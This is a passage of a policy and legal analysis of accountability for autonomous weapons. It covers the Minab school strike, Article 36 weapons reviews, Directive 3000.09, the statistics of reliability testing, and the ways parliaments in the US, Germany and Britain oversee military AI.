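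They warn against relying on Article 8, which writers on the subject often cite. That article concerns private groups acting for a state, and the International Court of Justice interpreted the underlying rule very strictly in Nicaragua's case against the United States in 1986. Even financing, equipping and choosing targets for a rebel force was not enough to make the United States responsible for everything the rebels did. Applying this test to a state's own drone would make the state's responsibility needlessly hard to prove.

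State responsibility still requires a breach of the law, and it is disputed whether an honest mistake is a breach. According to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, the duty of distinction is objective, so a target must actually be military, while the United States considers it enough that the attacker reasonably believed in good faith that it was. On the American view, the third commander's attack might have been lawful, in which case the state would owe the families nothing.

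Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, argued in 2016 that autonomous weapons could do things that look like war crimes, such as sinking a cruise ship, even though no person had acted intentionally or recklessly. She proposed "war torts", which would make states liable for the serious violations their weapons cause. A tort is a wrong for which the victim can claim compensation even if no one has committed a crime. Crootof compared the situation to the Industrial Revolution, when accidents led courts to develop modern tort law.

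The proposal would compensate the families without first requiring a culprit. It would also give a finance ministry a reason to care about error rates. However, a rich state might treat the payments as a running cost, and compensation does little to deter an officer who doesn't pay it. Enforcement is the larger problem. The International Court of Justice can hear a claim only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and the courts of one country usually refuse to judge the wartime acts of another, so families with a right to compensation may have nowhere to claim it.

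### Whether existing law is enough

People who think existing law suffices can point out that much of it already applies. The state is responsible for its army's weapons, and a commander who launches one has the same duties as any other attacker. Military codes also punish carelessness that falls short of a war crime. Just Security cites Article 92 of the American Uniform Code of Military Justice, which makes dereliction of duty an offence. The prosecutor must prove that the accused had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and failed to perform it, even if only through negligence. If regulations required commanders to read the test report, an American officer who never asked for it could face a court-martial, and the prosecutor would not have to prove an intention to kill civilians.

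Zamani, by contrast, argues that the more people contribute to a weapon, and the less any of them understands it, the harder it becomes to find one person with the state of mind the law requires. He wants legal accountability built into how armies deploy and supervise these weapons. One device he discusses is the advance control directive, in which a commander records before a mission what the weapon is to do and on what legal basis. He doubts that machines will interpret these directives reliably, but even a directive that the weapon misread would show a court what the commander knew and intended.

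Existing law seems adequate for the clearest cases and for the liability of states. Its weakness is in dealing with an officer who knows of a serious danger to civilians and launches anyway, hoping none will be harmed. The Rome Statute does not make that officer liable, and a dereliction charge treats the deaths as an administrative failure. A national legislature could make it a crime to launch an autonomous weapon in reckless disregard of known errors, without waiting for a treaty. The law would also need a separate offence for contractors who hide faults, because dereliction covers only service members.

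None of this matters much if armies do not investigate and prosecute. A 2026 strike in which people chose the target shows that this problem is not limited to autonomous weapons.

### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab while classes were in session. The United States is the only country in the war known to use Tomahawks. Early death counts reached 175. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that Minab's prosecutor later put the toll at 156 and that independent investigators counted 157 dead, including 123 children.

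The missiles flew to coordinates that people had given them, so they were not autonomous weapons. Several news organisations reported that American military investigators had preliminarily found in March that US forces were probably responsible. According to these reports, the Defense Intelligence Agency still listed the school as part of the neighbouring naval base, and officers at Central Command used that entry to produce the coordinates without checking it against recent pictures. These would have shown a fence, three public entrances and a sports field painted on the asphalt.

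The Pentagon has disclosed much less in public. In May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said its inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. The administration had not directly accepted responsibility by mid-September, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

A fact-finding mission of the UN Human Rights Council, which reported on 17 September, has made the most detailed official findings so far. It concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, and that neither a stray missile nor an attack on the base next door explained the damage. It found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. A criminal court would apply a higher standard of proof, and the report is not legally binding. The White House dismissed the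 report, and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility.

The missile could have been aimed at the building without anyone knowing it was a school. The mission accused the United States of recklessness and described the failure to identify the school as "beyond mere negligence" (Anzalone, 2026, *UN Report*). Before the mission reported, Just Security thought a war-crimes case was unlikely to succeed because nobody in the targeting chain appeared to have known what the building was. The two conclusions differ largely because the mission, like the Yugoslav tribunal, treated recklessness as enough, while Just Security relied on the Rome Statute, which requires intent and knowledge.

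The mission's choice of crime is also open to question. A precise missile that hits the building it was aimed at is not indiscriminate in the everyday sense, so the charge depends on treating a reckless failure to verify the target as equivalent to an indiscriminate attack. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have said more to make its case convincing. The failure to verify is easier to condemn. The building was stationary and satellites could photograph it, so checking it was clearly feasible, and Just Security considers the failure to do so a likely violation of the duty to take precautions, regardless of intent.

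Command responsibility faces the same obstacle here as it did with the drone. Just Security doubts that it applies because the commanders do not seem to have consciously disregarded a clear warning, but Article 28 sets that test for civilian superiors. For a military commander, it is enough that he should have known. The greater difficulty is that command responsibility requires a subordinate to have committed a crime. If every officer in the chain was merely careless, then under the Rome Statute there was no crime for a superior to prevent, even though all the subordinates were human.

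Two facts could change this. After the first explosion, the principal reportedly moved pupils to a prayer room, which another missile then hit. If anyone with the power to stop the later missiles knew what the first had struck, the case would become far more serious. The Decoder also reports that the military missed a note saying the site was a school. Under *Blaškić*, much would depend on who had received that note.

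It is still unclear what part software played. The campaign used the Maven Smart System, but that does not show that the system chose this target. In March Central Command declined to tell The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) whether AI had any role, and around the same time officials said an error by an AI system was unlikely. In September Bloomberg reported that officials involved in the unpublished review blamed flawed intelligence, outdated imagery, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. Some accounts went further. For example, the headline of Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, presents one of these four factors as the cause. The officials' account remains an allegation until the Pentagon publishes the review, and it doesn't establish which program was involved or what it did.

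Just Security plausibly suggests that a program such as Maven may have carried over the outdated entry and made it look more reliable than it was. Even if that happened, the officers who approved the target still had a duty to check it. Crootof argues similarly in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026). She compares Minab with an American strike that killed at least 42 people at an Afghan medical facility in 2015 and the Kabul strike of 2021, which the United States described as a "tragic incident" and a "tragic mistake".

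Just Security considers dereliction of duty the most realistic charge, if investigators can trace the failure to update the entry to a particular service member. Prosecution at the International Criminal Court is unlikely, because neither Iran nor the United States has joined it. The court could act only if Iran accepted its jurisdiction over the strike or the Security Council referred the matter, and the United States could veto a referral.

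No one appears to have been held accountable for the deaths. President Trump first said that Iran was responsible, but by June he was saying "mistakes are made", according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). In July, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, CNN reported that the military had delayed the intelligence review that normally follows such a strike. Members of Congress demanded the findings that month, and in September Representative Thomas Massie filed a resolution to impeach Hegseth that mentions the school. In October Bloomberg reported that the investigation had been almost finished for months and that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to withhold it until after the 3 November elections. None of these accounts mentions a court-martial or a disciplinary penalty.

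## Reviewing a weapon's rules before it is used

A weapons review is a state's legal examination of a new weapon before anyone uses it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires every state that has joined the treaty to carry out these reviews. A good review might have caught the error in the bus case, while a prosecutor would begin work only after eleven people had died.

### What Article 36 requires

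A state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". A weapon counts as new if it is new to that state, so a country that buys a drone other countries already use must still review it. Reviewers first check whether any treaty bans the weapon outright, as one does for blinding lasers. They then ask whether the weapon causes suffering that serves no military purpose, and whether soldiers can direct it at a military target and limit its effects.

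A rifle passes review easily because a soldier can aim it, and the reviewers needn't consider whom each soldier will shoot. The patrol's drone aims itself, so they have to examine its target profile, its error rates and the places where it will fly. The same drone might pass for a desert road with only army traffic but fail for a road with farm lorries. The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol tells reviewers to consider the normal use they expect at the time, so the reliability of an approval depends on how well they predict commanders' use of the weapon.

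Each state decides who reviews its weapons. The reviewers are usually lawyers in the armed forces or the defence ministry, though some states use a committee that includes engineers and doctors. Reviewers therefore tend to work for the institution that wants the weapon, and no international body checks their conclusions.

More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, but published counts generally list only about twenty that are known to review weapons systematically. Others may do so without saying so publicly. The Protocol doesn't require states to publish their findings. A few, including Britain, have described their procedures, but they nearly always keep their conclusions about particular weapons secret.

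The United States has not joined the Protocol but has reviewed the legality of its weapons as a matter of policy since 1974. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) distinguishes this legal review from two other American procedures, in which senior officials decide whether an autonomous weapon satisfies Pentagon policy and testers establish what it can do.

### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense first issued its policy on autonomous weapons in 2012. The current text, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate", as Liang (2026) also notes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. American policy does not require a "human in the loop", and the phrase never appears in it, according to *DOD Is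 Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

One argument for the loose wording is that a single specific rule would suit neither missile defence nor drone attacks. A person can't approve each shot at a missile that will arrive in seconds, but could often look at a truck before a drone attacks it. However, the loose wording means the patrol's commander could claim to have exercised appropriate judgement just by choosing the road and the half hour. The officials who review the drone decide whether that is enough.

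Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it before forces field it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, take part in both decisions. The under secretary for research joins them for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. Before development, they verify that the weapon will keep to the time and area its commander intends and, if it can't, will break off the attack or seek an operator's input. The patrol's drone has no operator available, so it would have to break off. Before fielding, they verify among other things that realistic tests have taken place, that operators understand the weapon's limits, and that lawyers have finished their review.

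Many weapons don't need these approvals. The main exemptions are for:

- weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected
- supervised weapons that defend bases, or ships and vehicles with people on board, against missiles and other objects
- supervised weapons that defend drones on operations against objects
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as some jammers

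The Phalanx fits the second exemption when a crew supervises it. The patrol's drone fits none of the exemptions, because choosing a general class of targets, such as military trucks, does not count as selecting a target under the directive.

Other weapons, including mines and cyber weapons, fall outside the directive altogether. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that it also does not apply to the Central Intelligence Agency, which has played an active part in American drone strikes. Breaking Defense reported that Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office in charge of the policy, said it does not cover early research.

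In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, though not the legal review or the directive's rules on testing. But commanders will most want a weapon like the patrol's drone in the middle of a war, when almost any need can seem urgent. Section 1061 of the U.S. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* now requires notice of these waivers.

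It is hard to know how well the procedure works, because hardly anyone outside the Pentagon has seen how reviewers answer the questions it publicly requires them to consider. Ten years after the first directive, no part of the Pentagon had triggered the full review, as Horowitz confirmed in FedScoop's *Pentagon's autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon that needed it, or developers had kept their designs within the exemptions to avoid it. A year later, officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons they had reviewed or would review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

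### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The department previously had to reissue, update or cancel its directives only once a decade. The order, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), could lead to looser or stricter rules. It calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also for rigorous testing and for AI that its operators can monitor and correct.

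The deadline passed on 3 September. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a Xinhua report drawing on The Washington Post, reported that the government had published no new version by late September. None appears to have become public by early December either, so the 2023 text is still the best guide to American policy.

According to the same report, American and Russian diplomats at the UN talks in September pushed to delete clauses that would have required that weapons work predictably and reliably and that people review the targets AI systems identify. Several of the deleted clauses resembled parts of the 2023 directive. This is weak evidence of what the American government wants from the rewrite, since a government may refuse to accept an international rule that it is content to follow at home.

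People also disagree about what the new version should cover. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon still thinks of an autonomous weapon as something that flies or explodes, although software that directs many drones at once increasingly chooses the targets. It says the definition should include that software. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favours a more modest update.

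CSIS is right that reviewers should examine the central program that directs drones as well as the drones themselves. Suppose such a program assigns target trucks to twenty drones and decides how many civilian deaths to accept for each strike. Reviewers who examined only the drones would find no casualty threshold in them. CSIS notes that the existing definition depends on what a system does, so reviewers could arguably include the program already, but an explicit rule would stop a developer from arguing that it is exempt.

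### What a reviewer learns about values

Suppose the lawyers review the drone with its casualty threshold of five. They have to decide whether forces could use it lawfully, and killing five bystanders to destroy a truck might sometimes be proportionate. One lawyer might approve the drone and leave the number to the rules of engagement. Another, persuaded by Sari's argument about weapons that nobody can contact, might insist on zero. The review does not require either of them to find out who proposed five, why, or what other numbers that person considered.

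The senior officials' review comes closer to examining the weapon's rules. Before development, they verify that the design "accounts for risks to non-targets, consistent with commander and operator intent". This checks whether the weapon will do what its commanders and operators intend. A drone that reliably attacks when five non-target deaths are expected, but not when six are, would pass if the general wanted a limit of five. A drone with a limit of 50 would also pass if the general wanted that, and only the legal review might stop it.

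Reliability involves a similar choice. The directive requires developers to minimise failures, which it defines as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". That is reasonable, because any drone that fires can hit the wrong vehicle. The directive makes the under secretary for research responsible for overseeing minimum standards of risk and reliability, but it contains no figure. Somebody has to decide how many attacks on the wrong vehicle are acceptable, and citizens cannot learn from the directive who decided or what they chose.

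A review can still expose values that nobody meant to build in. If testers report separate error rates for buses, new lorries and old army lorries, rather than one average for all civilian vehicles, reviewers may notice that the drone attacks farmers who bought army surplus, and trace this to the labelling instructions. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which the directive incorporates, would support such scrutiny. They require the department to take deliberate steps to reduce unintended bias and to let relevant staff, though not the public, audit data sources and design records.

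Written principles also need people to apply them. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog, reported that military AI projects do not always closely follow the Pentagon's own guidelines (Eisner 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The projects it surveyed included software for recognising targets and for seeing through camouflage.

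### Approvals that go out of date

The directive requires a new senior review of an approved weapon if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials approved. Moving a drone's patrol from a desert to a town would probably require a new review. It is much less clear whether retraining its software on last week's pictures would, and the engineers who want to install the update may be the first to judge.

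They could easily judge wrongly. Wood and Hamilton point out that even small changes to the training data can significantly alter how a model behaves, often in ways that are hard to work out. Wood and Hamilton also say that thorough testing can take longer than a developer needs to produce the next version. If testing takes six weeks and a new version comes out every two weeks, the results will be for software that is three versions old.

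Updates cannot simply be forbidden, because an enemy who puts tyres on tanks can make last month's software useless, and a drone that attacks green buses needs correcting quickly. The directive makes rapid reprogramming a condition of approval. It also requires appropriate tests after each change to confirm that the critical safety features still work. Such tests can show that the drone still stays within its map boundary, but they may not reveal that it has started to confuse a new type of bus with a troop carrier.

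Wood and Hamilton propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence companies so that review runs alongside development. An adviser could question the instruction to label every green lorry as military before labellers applied it to thousands of pictures, which would be better than finding the mistake after the drone was finished. But companies would decide when to ask for advice, and the advisers would have no power of oversight, so a company that wanted to hide a fault could simply not consult them. The state would still need separate reviewers who had no part in the design.

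### Three thousand trials

Suppose a ministry wants to be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 of the drone's attacks will be wrongful. If the true rate were exactly one in 1,000, the drone would have a 0.999ⁿ chance of completing *n* independent trials without a wrongful attack. That chance first falls below 5% at 2,995 trials, so the ministry needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. If the drone fails once, the total rises to more than 4,700.

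A hundred trials without a failure rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 3%. A drone that wrongly attacked one target in 50 would have a 13% chance of passing all 100.

The ministry also has to measure what share of the drone's attacks are wrongful. At the strict setting in the earlier example, the drone mistook one in 1,000 civilian vehicles for a truck. With 300 civilian vehicles on the road, it made 0.3 wrongful attacks on average for every 6 correct ones, so nearly 5% of its attacks were wrongful. To bring that share down to one in 1,000, the software could mistake only about one civilian vehicle in 50,000. If an official told a minister that the drone had "an error rate of one in a thousand", the minister would probably assume that one attack in 1,000 was wrongful, when the true share was about fifty times higher.

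Testers can fly the drone unarmed over real traffic and record what it would have attacked. At about six would-be attacks per patrol, 3,000 trials would take 500 patrols, or 250 hours in the air, and some 150,000 civilian vehicles would pass below. A serious programme could do this, but the ministry would have to repeat the test for every new version whose behaviour might have changed.

The calculation also holds only if the trials are independent and resemble actual use. Flying 3,000 times past the same ten trucks on a dry test range would meet neither condition. If no green buses with roof racks run where the testers fly, 3,000 perfect trials do not show how the weapon would perform on a road where one passes every evening. The directive encourages simulation, which makes trials cheaper, but a simulated road contains only the vehicles that somebody thought to include.

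Part of the job of the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is to catch such omissions. The director's office sets standards for realistic tests, approves the test plans of major programmes, and judges whether the weapons have met the standards. The administration's budget request for fiscal year 2027 would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, Liang reports, while a Senate draft would write duties for it into law. If the cut went through, the armed services could still test their own weapons, but they would have far fewer independent experts to point out omissions such as the missing buses.

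Mathematics doesn't determine whether one in 1,000 is the right target. An army that carried out 10,000 attacks at that rate would expect ten wrongful ones. To support a claim of one in 10,000, a ministry would need about 30,000 perfect trials, so its testing budget limits how safe it can honestly claim a weapon is. If it cuts that budget but fields weapons at the same pace, it accepts more uncertainty about how many civilians they will kill.

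### What a review file would need

Some researchers want to give every AI system a legally responsible owner. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose a register that ties each system, including autonomous weapons, to one or more identified people or organisations. That would tell the bus passengers' families where to start, but a single name for the whole drone would not tell them who set its confidence threshold. An outsider who wanted to trace each rule to its author would need a file containing:

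1. every encoded rule and its current setting, with the name of the person who chose it, the date, the reasons and the alternatives that person rejected
2. the instructions given to the labellers, the origin of the training pictures and a sample of the labelled results
3. the number of trials and failures for each type of vehicle, with the places, weather and traffic in which the tests took place, and a list of what the testers left out
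4. a digital fingerprint of the software they tested, which would reveal any later alteration, and the name of whoever decided that an update needed no new review
5. the legal opinion, the uses it assumed, any disagreement among the reviewers, and any exemption or waiver with the name of the official who granted it
6. the forecast of military and civilian vehicles the drone would hit on each planned road, signed by the person who had the authority to cancel the flight

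## What parliaments can learn, require and forbid

A complete review file is of little use to citizens if it stays inside the defence ministry. Democratic oversight is the power of elected bodies to learn of, question, limit or forbid what the armed forces do. A parliament that wanted the patrol's casualty threshold lowered from five to zero could write the figure into law, withhold money, refuse to approve the deployment, demand notice of it, or hold an inquiry afterwards. So far parliaments have mostly applied these powers to whole weapons and wars, and seldom to a weapon's settings.

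### Writing the rule into law

Parliaments have already banned one weapon that strikes without a person choosing the target. Belgium outlawed anti-personnel mines in 1995, two years before other states agreed on a treaty against them. A mine has one encoded rule, to explode when somebody steps on it, so legislators could describe the weapon in a sentence. The patrol's drone has many rules, and an engineer can change most of them in an afternoon. A law that only permits or bans the drone does not change who chooses those rules.

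Some settings suit a statute better than others. "A weapon that nobody can recall may not attack if its software predicts any civilian deaths" is a rule that an engineer can implement and a tester can check. Requiring a drone to be "99% certain" would be a mistake, because that figure is only the software's score, and the share of wrongful attacks at a given score rises when fewer trucks use the road. A legislature would do better to cap the share of wrongful attacks in tests on realistic traffic.

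In March 2024, the Inter-Parliamentary Union, to which most national parliaments belong, adopted a resolution that supported binding international rules on autonomous weapons and urged parliaments to press their governments for them. The resolution is not binding, and a parliament that agrees with it still has to decide what its own law should require.

### The American defence bill for 2027

The National Defense Authorization Act sets Pentagon policy each year. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes it as one of the few bills that Congress must pass annually, so legislators attach many rules to it that would fail as separate bills. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee used its draft of the act to try to regulate autonomous weapons and military AI for the first time, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying*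 (2026).

The draft largely follows a bill by two Democratic senators, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and Liang reports that the committee's Republican majority accepted it. It repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" from Directive 3000.09 and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Unlike the directive, it spells out much of what that responsibility requires. Operators must be able to supervise a system, receive adequate data about it, intervene or stop it, and take manual control if it fails. The system must keep records of the data and logic it uses to select targets. The draft would also write the Pentagon's existing review procedure into law, and it urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

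These conditions, read strictly, would ground the patrol's drone, since nobody can supervise or stop a weapon that has no radio link. The Pentagon could reply that the half-hour limit and the abort rule count as ways of ending an attack, and American courts rarely settle such disputes. Basumallik and colleagues also point out that the Senate draft does not mention the waiver for urgent military need, so it is unclear whether the waiver would survive.

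The House Armed Services Committee left more to the Pentagon. Its May draft, *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, would give the department a year to update the directive, and lists subjects for the new policy without deciding most of them. According to Basumallik and colleagues, a later version added procedures for identifying the commanders or operators who authorise, supervise and end the use of force.

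| | Senate committee | House committee |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | Supervision, a way to stop the weapon, and manual control | "Realistic and combat-effective" rules on intervention, which the Pentagon would write |
| Records | Target-selection data and logic | "Auditability, traceability, and accountability", left undefined |
| Failures | A repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses | A programme to report, track and correct AI incidents and vulnerabilities |
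| Nuclear weapons | No AI in any decision to launch or detonate one | No ban in the section on autonomous weapons |

The House text is less demanding but could give legislators more information. It explicitly covers software that develops or recommends targets, so it would apply to a system like Maven as well as to the patrol. The May draft would also require reports to Congress twice a year until the end of 2032, listing the systems the Pentagon had reviewed and whether it had approved, restricted or suspended them. Officials declined to give reporters that information in 2023. A good law would include both the Senate's target records, which would be more useful to investigators, and the House's reports, which would be more useful to legislators voting on the next year's funding.

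Neither version would reliably reveal who chose an encoded rule. Under the Senate draft, a record of the bus strike might show that the match score was 0.93 and the threshold was 0.90. That would explain why the drone fired, but the committee would still have to ask who chose 0.90 and what other settings they had considered.

Several Democrats introduced rival bills that June. Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, which he developed with Representative Suhas Subramanyam, supplied substantial parts of the committee's text. A scholar interviewed by Small Wars Journal (2026) saw the bill as a response to the fear that civilians might die "without any clear human decision-maker in the chain". Senator Kirsten Gillibrand wanted to ban AI from choosing targets for nuclear weapons as well as from launching them. The committee left out the ban on choosing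 targets, so a president could still make the final choice from a list that software had drawn up. Senator Elissa Slotkin offered another proposal.

Senator Schiff's bill in the U.S. Senate would require a named commander for each engagement or class of engagements, and records of what human operators did. It defines the commander as the highest-ranking officer with operational or administrative command over the weapon, so an army could not shift the blame onto a lieutenant. But that officer might be a general who knows nothing about the particular flight, so the bill would work better if it also required naming whoever approved it.

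The full Senate voted 50 to 46 on 14 July to begin considering the committee's bill, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), but the motion needed 60 votes and failed. Negotiators instead combined the committee's bill with the one the House passed on 22 July, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the result on 8 December. The House released a version the same day, and judging by the headline of Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026), the two sides had not settled everything.

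The early titles of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) cover buying and testing weapons. They keep a House proposal for a repository of test sites and include a section on the deputy directors of the independent testing office and the availability of that office's annual reports. Other sections in these titles concern greater autonomy, including requirements for unmanned ships and a plan for reconnaissance formations built around drones. The June drafts on human judgment, target records and nuclear launch show what each committee was prepared to support. Negotiators often soften or drop such provisions, so the drafts need to be compared with the December wording before anyone relies on them. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) had urged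 Congress to keep strong safeguards in the bill.

### Withholding money

Legislators who can't agree on a rule can sometimes still withhold funding. For decades the budget committee of the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, has had to approve defence contracts worth more than €25 million. In December 2020 the Social Democrats, then in the governing coalition, declined to support arming the drones Germany leases from Israel. The drones stayed unarmed until the committee approved missiles for them in April 2022.

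That was a real veto, and it forced ministers to argue in public for more than a year. But legislators could use it only when the government bought the missiles. If a later software update cost less than €25 million, no one would have to bring it to the committee, even if it doubled the number of civilian vehicles that a weapon attacks.

The US Congress has withheld money to obtain documents. In its defence act for 2026, it held back a quarter of Hegseth's travel budget until the Pentagon handed over unedited video of its attacks on boats near Latin America and the orders behind them. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the committee's draft for 2027, also limits travel money for the defence secretary's office. A committee could likewise release money for the patrol's flights only after receiving the error rates and the name of whoever set the casualty threshold. This works best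 when the money matters to the official who controls the documents, which is presumably why Congress chose the travel budget.

### Voting on the deployment

The German government needs the Bundestag's consent before it sends armed forces into action abroad. The Constitutional Court derived this rule from the constitution in 1994, and a 2005 law sets out the procedure. The government's request must state the mission, the area, the legal basis, the maximum number of soldiers, their capabilities, the planned duration and the cost. Members can approve or reject the request but not amend it. They can withdraw their consent later.

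The law doesn't require the government to disclose a confidence threshold or a casualty threshold. Because members cannot amend the request, they bargain over its wording beforehand. A coalition party could make its votes conditional on a sentence limiting unsupervised drones to strikes with no expected civilian deaths. That would be the most direct control an elected body could have over the patrol, but a member who objected only to the drone would have to threaten to vote against the whole mission.

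Laws like these grew out of concern for soldiers, which can make them a poor fit for machines. The American War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires the president to end "hostilities" after 60 days unless Congress authorises them. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that its air campaign in Libya, which included drone strikes, did not amount to hostilities, partly because Americans faced little danger. The Trump administration made a similar argument in 2025 about its attacks on boats. If governments can avoid a vote by keeping their own people safe, replacing soldiers with drones removes both the need for consent and the main domestic pressure against fighting. Germany's law applies when soldiers take part in an armed operation. It probably covers a drone that soldiers launch, but legislators could remove the doubt by adding weapons to the definition.

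British law does not require a parliamentary vote before military action. Ministers have sometimes asked the House of Commons for one since the invasion of Iraq in 2003, and in 2013 the Commons refused to support strikes on Syria. Later governments bombed Syria in 2018 and Yemen in 2024 without asking first.

### Notices Congress already receives

Congress has gradually required the Pentagon to tell it more about autonomous weapons. The 2024 defence act gave the Pentagon 30 days to brief the defence committees on any change to Directive 3000.09. The 2025 act required annual reports, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Section 1061 of the 2026 act requires written notice within 30 days of any waiver. As Basumallik and colleagues explain, this notice must be unclassified but can include a secret annex. It must also describe the weapon and give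 the reason for the waiver and its expected duration.

If the patrol's drone flew twice a day under a waiver, on the strict setting and with 300 civilian vehicles on the road each time, it would attack 18 civilian vehicles on average in the 30 days before Congress had to learn of the waiver. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that the Pentagon should also have to report when it extends a waiver, since an open-ended one might otherwise last for years unnoticed. They also suggest letting detailed rules expire after one or two years, so that Congress would have to look again at what the weapons had done.

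Congress learns from these notices that a weapon exists and that officials approved it or skipped a step. The waiver notice does not have to include the weapon's settings. Legislators can use it to start a conversation only if they know what to ask for.

### Inquiries

A select committee of the House of Lords, the unelected upper house of the British Parliament, spent most of 2023 studying AI in weapons. Its report, *Proceed with Caution*, asked the government to define autonomous weapons, ensure human control throughout a weapon's life and keep AI out of nuclear command. The committee wanted Parliament at the centre of decisions about these weapons, and warned ministers not to use secrecy to avoid accountability.

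The government replied in February 2024 that it did not intend to adopt an official definition. It repeated that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing them, and that people would always be involved in a way suited to the context. The Labour government elected later that year has kept much the same position.

Parliament cannot easily hold a minister to a promise about weapons that the minister will not define. Royal Navy ships carry the Phalanx, which is an autonomous weapon in the ordinary sense, so the British promise is true only if "fully" autonomous means something narrower. The government reasonably worries that a fixed definition would go out of date or limit its options in negotiations. It could address this by publishing a definition for use in Parliament and revising it every year. The inquiry at least forced ministers to put their refusal in writing,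 where later committees can quote it.

Inquiries into particular attacks can go much further. In September 2009 a German colonel near Kunduz, in Afghanistan, called in an American air strike on two fuel tankers that the Taliban had seized. The strike killed scores of people, many of them civilians who had come to collect fuel. The Bundestag's defence committee can turn itself into a committee of inquiry, and must do so if a quarter of its members demand it. The committee questioned the colonel and senior ministers over many months. Franz Josef Jung, defence minister at the time of the strike, had already resigned from the cabinet over information his ministry held back.

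The committee could reconstruct the colonel's decision because there were radio exchanges with the pilots, reports from an informant, and witnesses who remembered them. If the patrol's drone had attacked the tankers, a committee would have depended on whatever the drone recorded and on whether anyone recovered the recording. A future inquiry would therefore need the target records that the Senate draft requires.

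### Why elected bodies see so little

Ashley Deeks calls the combination of secret institutions and opaque software a "double black box". The outer box is the secrecy around military and intelligence work, which keeps most legislators, judges and journalists from seeing decisions. The inner box is the software, whose workings even its designers may not understand. A legislator with a security clearance can get past the secrecy and still find no one who can explain the software.

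The two problems make each other worse because secrecy keeps out the experts who could help legislators understand the software. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller learned about a secret surveillance programme in a restricted briefing. He wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer, could not consult his staff, and so felt unable to evaluate what he had heard. A senator who received the patrol's error rates under the same conditions might find the figure "one in a thousand" reassuring, with no statistician to ask about it.

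Congress once had its own source of advice, the Office of Technology Assessment, but stopped funding it in 1995. Legislators' thin expertise shows in the laws they draft. The 2026 defence act orders the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems by January 2028, and defines a major system as one with at least 500 users a year. Chatbots for office staff easily qualify. Basumallik and colleagues warn that some of the most powerful systems might have only a few users. The patrol's targeting software could be one of them if ten technicians load it and a dozen officers give it orders, because the people it kills do not count as users.

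Legislators also have little incentive to look for violations. In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz compared two kinds of oversight. In "police patrols", legislators search an agency's work for violations themselves. In "fire alarms", they set up rules that let citizens and organised groups complain, and step in when somebody does. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators sensibly prefer alarms, because patrols take time, mostly turn up nothing and earn no gratitude from voters, while answering a complaint earns a constituent's gratitude.

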